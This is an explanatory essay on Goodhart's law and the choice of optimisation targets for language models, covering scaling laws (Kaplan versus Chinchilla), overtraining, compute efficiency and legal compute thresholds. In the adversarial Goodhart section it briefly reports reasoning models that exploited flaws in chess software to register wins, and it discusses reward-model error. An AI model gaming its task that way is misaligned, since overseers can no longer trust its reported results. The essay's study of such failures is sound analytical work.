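# Choosing what to optimise in AI development: measured outcomes or proxies such as compute, data and parameters

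## What an optimisation target is and how a good measure fails

An optimisation target is the quantity an AI developer uses to choose between options, such as two datasets, designs or training runs. Developers of large language models (neural networks that produce text by predicting it piece by piece) mostly want general capability, meaning a system that does many kinds of useful work well. They can't measure that directly, so they use a target they can measure.

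Some of these quantities are outcome measures, which record what a finished or partly trained system achieves, such as its test score or the share of its work that clients accept. Others are input proxies, which count what goes into the system. These are its parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, whose count is usually called the model's size), the tokens of its training text (pieces roughly the size of a word fragment) and its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). A proxy is any quantity that stands in for what the developer wants because it is cheaper, faster or easier to measure. Most outcome measures are proxies too. A test score, for example, describes what the system does but only stands in for useful work.

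Using the true goal is often impossible. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) explains that the goal may take too long to compute, may be impossible to describe in a form a computer could use, or may be unknown. In the paper's example, institutions that cannot define a good scientist look at the impact of the scientist's work instead, and since impact is also hard to define precisely, they count citations.

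### How far each candidate lies from useful work

The candidates form a rough order, from what a developer knows before training starts to what it learns long after release.

| Candidate target | What it counts | When the developer knows it | What lies between it and useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Adjustable numbers in the network | Before training | How well training makes use of them |
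| Tokens | Amount of training text | Before training | The quality of the text and the network's capacity to learn from it |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations | Before training | How efficiently design and data turn operations into skill |
| Pretraining loss | Average error in predicting the next token of unseen text | During training | Whether better prediction brings better work |
| Benchmark score | Success on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule | Hours or days after a test run | Whether the tasks resemble the work |
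| Composite index | One number per model, from its scores on many benchmarks | After many test runs | The same doubt over a wider set of tasks, plus the choice of weights |
| Result in use | For example, work that a client accepts | Weeks or months after release | Luck, and the skill of the people using the system |

A proxy's distance from the goal is the number of conditions that must hold for a gain in the proxy to produce a gain in the goal. More parameters lead to more useful work only if training makes use of them, the network then predicts text better, better prediction improves performance on tasks, and those tasks resemble what people need.

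Measures close to the goal avoid most of these links, but they tend to be slower and less precise. Suppose that clients accept 60% of a system's work. A trial of 50 jobs estimates that share with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is too imprecise to distinguish the system from a rival at 65%, and the trial may take three months. A benchmark of 1,000 questions reduces the standard error to about 1.5 points and can finish overnight. A developer choosing among a hundred mixtures of training text cannot run a three-month client trial for each. It will probably compare all hundred by loss, compare the best few by benchmark, and measure results in use only for the finished system.

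Developers also need different targets at different stages of making a language model. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts the next token in a very large body of text. Before the main run begins, the developer has to choose the model's size, data and design, using input counts and the losses of small trial runs. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and solves tasks, through example answers and through rewards for the final answer or for each step towards it. In evaluation, the developer runs the model on benchmarks and decides whether to release it or keep working. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, point out that the objectives of the training stages partly conflict, so a model that does well on one stage's target may do somewhat worse on it after the next stage.

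The strength of optimisation pressure also varies. A team that compares five datasets by benchmark score applies weak pressure. A training algorithm that adjusts billions of parameters over thousands of steps to increase a reward searches vastly more possibilities, so it is much more likely to reach a result where the measure and the goal diverge.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy in the United Kingdom, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its best-known wording in a 1997 article on auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The American psychologist Donald Campbell arguably made the point earlier. Campbell's law says that the more people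 use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was school tests, which he thought were a fair indicator of achievement under ordinary teaching but a poor one once teachers aim at the scores.

Campbell's sentence, unlike Strathern's, covers damage to the activity itself as well as to the measure. Strathern's is too strong if taken literally, because many measures become less accurate when used as targets but are still worth using.

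In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. "Goodhart failure" also covers cases where the relationship only weakens. They distinguish four mechanisms.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise. This happens, for example, when a developer keeps whichever of several training runs scores highest on a short benchmark. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable because any inexact measure diverges from the goal at the top end of its range.

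*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the earlier relation between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For example, a model that learned to predict human ratings from ordinary answers may have to score answers unlike any in its training data. Sometimes the earlier relation was a simplification, such as a straight line fitted to a curve that looks straight over the observed range. In other cases the relation itself changes outside that range. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit.

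The *causal* variant requires an intervention. Someone acts on a correlation and, by doing so, changes the process that produced it. For example, a developer might see that large models score well and add only parameters, although earlier large models had also been trained on more text. The intervention may act on a shared cause of the goal and the measure, on a link between them, or on the measure itself. A teacher who alters grades changes the measure without changing what students have learned.

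*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant include the cobra effect in this category. The name comes from a story, perhaps a legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. Maier and colleagues recount an AI case in which reasoning models told to beat a chess engine often exploited flaws in the game's software to register a win.

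The variants often occur together, and it matters which are present because they need different remedies. A longer benchmark reduces noise and therefore the regressional loss, but it does not prevent a data supplier who has read the questions from tailoring the data to them.

### The best of 100 candidates

The regressional case is simple to calculate. Let each candidate model have a true value *V* and a measurement error *E*, which are independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer sees only the proxy *M* = *V* + *E* and picks the candidate with the highest *M* out of 100.

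Variances of independent quantities add, so *M* has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Half of the variance of *M* comes from *V*, so the best estimate of the winner's true value is *M*/2, or about 1.8. The highest true value among the 100 candidates would be about 2.5.

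The developer's chosen candidate therefore scores 3.5 but has a true value of only 1.8, while the best candidate available had a true value of 2.5. The choice is still much better than picking at random, which yields 0 on average, so the proxy is useful for choosing even though it greatly overstates the winner's value. The developer can easily detect the overstatement by measuring the winner again with a fresh, independent error. The second score will average 1.8, and the drop from 3.5 shows that the first score was inflated by noise that the selection favoured. This is the reason to use a held-out test, meaning one that played no part in the choice.

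The winner's expected true value depends heavily on the precision of the measure. Halving the error to a standard deviation of 0.5 raises that value to 2.2. Doubling the original error to a standard deviation of 2 lowers it to 1.1, even though the winning score rises to 5.6.

A wider search still finds better candidates in this setting, though the gap between score and true value also grows. With 10,000 candidates, the winning score is about 5.4 and the true value about 2.7. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that, for normal distributions, the correlation between measure and goal among the selected candidates goes to zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this situation benign because the goal keeps rising even as the proxy becomes less informative about differences among the top candidates. They also allowed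 the error to depend on the true value. If the true value has variance *a*, the error has variance *b*, and the two have covariance *c*, then the expected true value of candidates above a high threshold *m* is roughly *m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, this is *m*/2, which matches the example, where the true value is about half the score.

### When the error has heavier tails than the true value

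All of this assumes a normal distribution, in which a value more than five standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 3.5 million draws. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so very large values are unusual but do occur.

Suppose a candidate's proxy score of 10 is the sum of its true value and a measurement error. If both are normally distributed around zero with equal spread, the most likely split is about 5 each. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, the candidate is most likely an ordinary one with an error of about 10. The top of the ranking then consists mostly of ordinary candidates with large measurement errors.

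A small calculation shows the effect on a search. Suppose a scoring program is exact for 99 candidates in 100, but the other one triggers a fault that adds a bonus to its score. The bonuses are so large, and vary so widely, that the candidate with the biggest bonus always wins, whatever the true values are. The table gives the expected true value of the winner.

| Candidates compared | Truly best candidate | Winner under normal error | Winner under rare, huge error |
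|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | about 0 |

With ten candidates, the faulty program is the better of the two measures because it is usually exact. With a hundred, the chance of at least one fault is 63%. With a thousand, a fault is almost certain, and the developer picks a candidate effectively at random that has a very high score.

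Maier and colleagues summarise the mathematical results by comparing the tails of the true goal and the error. Optimising the proxy remains useful when the goal has the heavier tail. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal among top candidates shrinks to zero, and optimisation becomes useless. The correlation then turns negative, and optimisation becomes harmful because the expected goal falls as the proxy rises. The theorems come from El-Mhamdi and Hoang and from Majka and El-Mhamdi, who proved them for particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues acknowledge this limit but still take relative tail thickness to be the main factor.

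In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out, the goal is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, so the probability of a large error falls only as a fixed power of its size. As selection tightens, the expected goal value of the selected candidates first rises, then drops sharply, and ends at the average for all candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough warning from such cases. If goal and measure have correlation *ρ* across all candidates, keeping a share smaller than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) may be counter-productive. That share is about 48% even for a correlation of 0.9, and 14% for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The warning does not hold in every case, though. When they also gave the goal a power-law tail, thinner than the error's, selection began to do harm only when it kept about one candidate in four million.

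El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm, using a measure that underestimated how far the recommendations would shift the user's tastes. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099 points, scored 986 on the true goal, while the best setting for that goal scored 56,539. They do not offer this toy model as evidence about real systems, but it shows that a measure can correlate well with a goal overall and still be a poor guide to it among the highest-scoring settings.

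There is little evidence on whether AI developers face heavy-tailed errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that hard selection under an independent, sufficiently heavy-tailed error ends up no better than no selection, while a light-tailed error lets the true value grow without limit. The paper also examined two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, which score answers in place of a human judge. One model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked approximately normal, and Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails elsewhere. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but the tail of the scores is only indirect evidence about the tail of the errors. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that real errors are independent of true value.

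Dependence between the error and the true value can matter as much as the tails. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors go together with low true values, and the true value falls towards its minimum as the proxy rises. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what one would expect from the simple rule.

Kwa and colleagues list bounded rewards among the ways to prevent the catastrophic case, and benchmark scores are bounded because none can exceed 100%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, speculatively, that a bound on the score may not be enough. The error is the difference between the score and the true value, so it can be enormous when the true value is terrible, even if the score is modest. For example, a system that scores 95% on a test may do damage in use that the test's scale cannot represent.

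Maier and colleagues go furthest, arguing that because nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose system, nobody can know the tail of the error or find the breaking point in advance. That much is hard to dispute. They also treat the harmful regime as a plausible default and call for a principled limit on optimisation. Treating it as the default is a judgement about how errors behave in systems with many unmeasured qualities, and neither the theorems nor the measurements by Kwa and colleagues establish it. Whether or not that judgement is right, it makes sense to take the more modest precaution of inspecting any candidate whose score is far above all the others before building on it.

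### A proxy that correlates with the outcome and misleads anyway

Medicine has long used proxies. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, define a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. Researchers use surrogates to make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper, and AI developers use proxies for much the same reasons. Estimates of the share of trials with a surrogate as their primary outcome range from 20% to 78%, depending on the field and the definition. Manyara and colleagues warn that these trials may reveal too little about harms, because they follow fewer patients for less time.

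The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the classic example of a proxy failing. Among people who have survived a heart attack, those with frequent extra heartbeats are at higher risk of sudden death. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. The investigators tested the drugs on 2,309 survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. By March 1989, 1,727 of them had responded to one of the drugs and been randomly assigned to either that drug or a placebo, so every patient in the comparison had already improved on the proxy, the frequency of extra beats.

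The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) says that after ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs tested, had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final analysis, whose abstract appears in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*, did not explain the mechanism of the extra deaths and found no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks or other non-fatal events. A team that had also measured those events would still have missed the harm, which appeared only in the deaths.

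This looks like what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart. The extra beats predicted death in untreated patients, but treating the beats did not improve survival. The review *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* mentions another case, fluoride treatment for osteoporosis, which increased both bone density and the number of fractures.

The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes two kinds of evidence researchers should have before they rely on a surrogate. The surrogate must be strongly associated with the outcome across individuals, and treatments' effects on the surrogate must be strongly correlated with their effects on the outcome across trials. The second kind is stronger, and the guideline's example is systolic blood pressure, for which researchers could cite a meta-analysis of randomised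 trials linking effects on blood pressure to effects on cardiovascular events and deaths.

The same requirement applies to AI development. A chart showing that models with lower loss or more parameters also do better work establishes only an association across models. To justify a target, a developer needs enough matched training runs, with deliberate changes to the data or the design, to show that the changes that improved the proxy were also the ones that improved the work.

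## Parameters, training tokens and compute as targets

Before the main training run, a developer knows little about its future model except the inputs. The compute budget depends on how many processors the developer can use and for how many weeks. The developer then has to divide that budget between a larger network and more text.

### Dividing a compute budget

Training compute *C* is approximately 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports detailed operation counts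 for six models, with totals within about 10% of 6*ND*.

With *C* fixed, doubling the parameters halves the text. To choose well, the developer has to know how the pretraining loss *L* depends on both, and Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. *A*/*N*ᵃ is the loss added by the network's limited size, and *B*/*D*ᵇ is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Researchers fit the constants *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* to the results of many smaller training runs. The published values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

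With compute fixed, a developer who raises *N* by 1% must cut *D* by 1%. The size penalty then falls by about *a*% and the text penalty rises by about *b*%. At the best division of compute, these changes cancel, so *a* × *A*/*N*ᵃ = *b* × *B*/*D*ᵇ. The best *N* therefore grows as *C* to the power *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* and *b* are equal, that exponent is 0.5, and a developer with a hundred times the compute should use ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

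### The race for parameters and its reversal

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, arrived at very different proportions. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found that loss fell along smooth curves as size, data or compute grew. Larger models also learned more from each token. They concluded that the best parameter count *N* grows as compute *C* to the power 0.73, and the best number of training tokens *D* only as *C* to the power 0.27. By that rule, a developer with 100 times the compute should use about 29 times the parameters but only 3.5 times the text. They advised training very large models on a modest amount of text and stopping well before the loss had levelled off.

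Over the following two years, developers mostly added parameters. The table shows the large models that Hoffmann and colleagues listed in 2022, with their own model, Chinchilla, at the end. The last three columns are calculated from the sizes and the published formula.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6*ND*) | Loss by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
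| LaMDA (Google) | 137 | 168 | 1.2 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 2.05 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 2.00 |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 2.00 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.99 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 |

The formula describes training on DeepMind's own text, so for the other companies' models the last column only estimates the loss that a model with the same parameter and token counts would have reached on that text. Even so, between GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG the parameter count tripled and compute rose 2.7-fold, while the predicted loss fell by only about 0.01.

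Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best division of compute between parameters and text in three ways: training models of fixed size for different lengths of time, varying model size within each of nine fixed compute budgets, and fitting the formula above to the final losses. The three methods gave exponents for *N* of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. Their rule of thumb became 20 tokens per parameter.

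They then tested the advice by building Chinchilla with roughly Gopher's compute budget, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. In the formula, Gopher has a size penalty of 0.052 and a text penalty of 0.251. Chinchilla's are 0.083 and 0.163, so its smaller size adds much less to the loss than the extra text removes. The total loss is about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, which means the geometric average probability given to the correct next token rises from 13.6% to 14.4%. By the 6*ND* count, Chinchilla used some 17% more compute, but this hardly affects the comparison, because using the same extra compute to train Gopher on more text would have lowered its loss only to 1.98.

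The benchmark gains were easier to see. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another broad set of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing NLG on three of the four common-sense tests for which both had scores, though it had less than a seventh as many parameters.

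The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. Chinchilla also used a different optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different vocabulary and different proportions of the same text, and Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two comparable runs at large scale. They also warned that test passages were more likely to appear in four times as much training text, so they gave more weight to MMLU and BIG-bench than to text-prediction tests. A smaller comparison removes much of this doubt. At a budget of 10²¹ operations, a 2.8-billion-parameter model of the shape they recommended reached a lower loss than a 4.7-billion-parameter model of the shape Kaplan and colleagues recommended.

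### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Two later studies found that this accounts for little of the gap, though the explanation is plausible. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their runs, so a short run stopped while the rate was still high and performed worse than it could have.

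*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the disagreement to what each team counted as a parameter. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings, the table that turns each token in a model's vocabulary into a list of numbers, out of *N* because the curves looked cleaner without them. The omission is trivial in a large model, but Pearce and Song estimate that embeddings make up half of a model with 10 million other parameters, and most of anything smaller. As models grow from that size, the count without embeddings rises proportionally faster than the true total, which makes the exponent too high.

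They checked this by using the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves over the range of model sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used, without counting embedding parameters. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted the embeddings and 0.74 when they didn't.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older result and then corrected it one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs on two text datasets.

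| Setup, each adding to the one before | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Counting the compute of the output layer | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each size, without decay | 0.50 to 0.52 |

The first row is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues applied a correction for batch size, the amount of text per training step, that the reproduction leaves out. Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues set it to 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Small models needed hardly more text than that in total, so they had to train for longer than was efficient to get past the warm-up. This made text seem less important as budgets grew, because its importance was exaggerated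 at small budgets.

A more recent paper, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), ranks tuning above every other factor. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted loss curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and got a reasonable curve under each of six ways of counting parameters. But they found no usable curve when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Their results are compatible with those of Pearce and Song, whose simulation included models with fewer than a thousand non-embedding parameters, a size at which the choice of counting method makes a very large difference.

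So the preference for parameters came from counting choices and settings that mattered only in small models, and the resulting trend was extrapolated to budgets thousands of times larger. This is close to a textbook case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, because a line was fitted to part of a curve that looked straight. Hoffmann and colleagues also extrapolated, since their largest fixed budget was about a two-hundredth of Gopher's. Building Chinchilla was therefore a valuable check.

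Their formula also needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that rounding the exponent *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the text penalty by around 13% for a typical dataset. They also found that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged its errors instead of summing them, which one of the original study's lead authors confirmed. The same fault made the uncertainty ranges so narrow that justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs.

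The corrected formula has *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *a* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *b* = 0.3658. It gives losses of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's loss is still lower, but the gap is roughly half what the original formula gave. The new fit also implies about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used, while the original fit implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the practical guidance robust.

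The correction changes whether a developer might conclude that extra parameters can make up for missing text. Under the published constants, even an infinitely large network trained on 300 billion tokens would fall just short of Chinchilla. The corrected constants imply that a network of about 2.2 trillion parameters could match Chinchilla with that many tokens, but training it would take nearly seven times as much compute.

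### Why developers overtrain small models

As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the 20-to-1 rule only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. A company that serves a model to the public also pays for the compute to run it, which is about two operations per parameter for every token the model reads or writes. It may therefore choose to spend more on training to get a smaller model. Developers call this overtraining, though it need not be a mistake.

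The corrected formula allows a rough calculation of what it costs to match Chinchilla's loss with fewer parameters.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute | Operations per token served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ | 0.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 31 × 10²³ | 0.35 × 10¹¹ |

Halving Chinchilla to 35 billion parameters while matching its predicted loss takes about 30% more training compute, but halves the compute needed for each token served. The savings offset the extra training after about 2.5 trillion tokens, which a popular service could reach. Halving the model again quadruples training compute, and the smaller model must serve roughly 66 trillion tokens before it uses less compute overall than the 35-billion-parameter one. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of training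 text is enough to match Chinchilla, because the predicted loss from limited model size alone exceeds Chinchilla's combined loss from limited size and data. The longer training runs lie outside the data used to fit the formula, so these figures show the general pattern of the trade-off more reliably than the exact break-even points.

Developers have moved a long way towards training smaller models on more tokens. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, over ninety times the rule of thumb of about 20. By the 6*ND* estimate, training it took more compute than training Chinchilla, although it is about a ninth of the size.

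### What goes wrong when a developer maximises parameters or tokens

The models of 2020 to 2022 show that targeting parameter count can lead to undertraining. Newer designs have also made the count ambiguous. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. With roughly 15 trillion training tokens, the 6*ND estimate of training compute is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations using the active parameters and eighteen times as much using the total. Both counts matter, because the active parameters determine the compute needed for each token, while the total determines the memory needed and adds some capacity. A team rewarded for total parameter count could raise it with little extra compute by adding experts that the model rarely uses.

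A developer can meet a token target by repeating data, but a model learns less from repeated text than from new text. In the formula, *D* stands for fresh text, and Hoffmann and colleagues made nearly all their runs on less than one pass through the data. In a 2023 study of training with limited data, Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes were nearly as good as fresh text, and that the benefit of further passes faded towards nothing. A developer can also meet the target by adding low-quality text, though data quality affects the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek in which the best ratio was lower for better data.

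Very long pretraining may also do harm that appears only after a model is tuned. Springer and colleagues took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, and trained each to follow instructions. Before this tuning, the model kept improving on every test as pretraining continued. After tuning, though, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a standard set of science questions. It performed at the level of a version with half as much pretraining.

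They attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes as pretraining continues. In a second experiment, they trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. As pretraining continues, the loss after adding noise first falls, because the model improves faster than it becomes fragile, and later rises, because the added fragility outweighs the improvement. Tuning disturbs the parameters in a similar way. Gentler tuning does less damage, but the model also learns less from it.

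It is unclear how far this worry extends to larger models. Springer and colleagues didn't see the effect in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the effect in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500. If the ratio is what matters, a 7-billion-parameter model would have to be trained on about 17 trillion tokens for a fair comparison.

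The cause may also be something developers can control, the lowering of the learning rate near the end of pretraining. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that this leaves the model in a sharp region, where small changes to the parameters change its predictions a lot. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose learning rate stayed constant for most of the run, the damage from tuning jumped just when the rate began to fall. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The length of the run probably has its own effect, since Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all of their small models and still found more fragility after longer training. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues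 for not lowering the rate at all, and its tests include billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens.

A developer choosing a target cannot detect this problem from loss. A team that compared its OLMo-1B versions before tuning would have chosen the one that performed worse afterwards.

### What goes wrong when a developer maximises compute

Compute is the best target of the three inputs because it reflects both model size and the amount of training text, and a developer can't raise it just by trading one for the other. But it still measures effort rather than results. Two runs can use the same compute and differ in capability as much as Gopher and Chinchilla do, and the capability a given amount of compute produces keeps changing as methods improve.

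Estimates of that change vary widely. OpenAI's Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown calculated in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. For language models, Ho and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Over three years, the compute needed would fall about sixfold at the low end of that range and almost 150-fold at the high end.

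Gundlach and colleagues questioned in 2025 whether there is a single rate of efficiency gain. Earlier estimates implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but their tests of the main innovations in small models, combined with published results for others, accounted for less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest seemed to come from changes that help more at larger scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the network design used in nearly all language models today. Other changes help less at larger scale. In experiments by Porian and colleagues, better warm-up and tuning lowered the loss considerably at small compute budgets but only slightly at large ones. A developer therefore can't safely multiply its compute by one standard efficiency factor and treat the result as a measure of progress.

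Developers can also shift effort to work that the chosen count leaves out. OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute figures, but Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch attributes the drop to OpenAI's focus on post-training, where the company was still working out how to use much more compute productively, and expected the next flagship model to exceed GPT-4.5's training compute.

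Scaling up pretraining improved GPT-4.5 at least as much as expected. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, used Meta's Llama 3 models to project how well a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute should perform, and found that GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded the projection. But developers could get better results for far less money from other parts of training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, who believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-4.5 was also expensive to use. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, lists prices 15 times those of GPT-4o for input and 10 times for output, and suggests that they reflected the model's size.

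The comparison also depends on what counts as training. Epoch's estimate covers only the final run, and Epoch thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. The compute a model uses while it answers can also improve results without any change in training. A lab that judged its progress by the size of its final runs would have counted GPT-5 as a step back.

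### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators also use compute as a proxy, because they need a test that works across companies to identify models that may be dangerous. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including by simulated attack), assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

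California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later tuning. Developers of these models must publish a report on each new one and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

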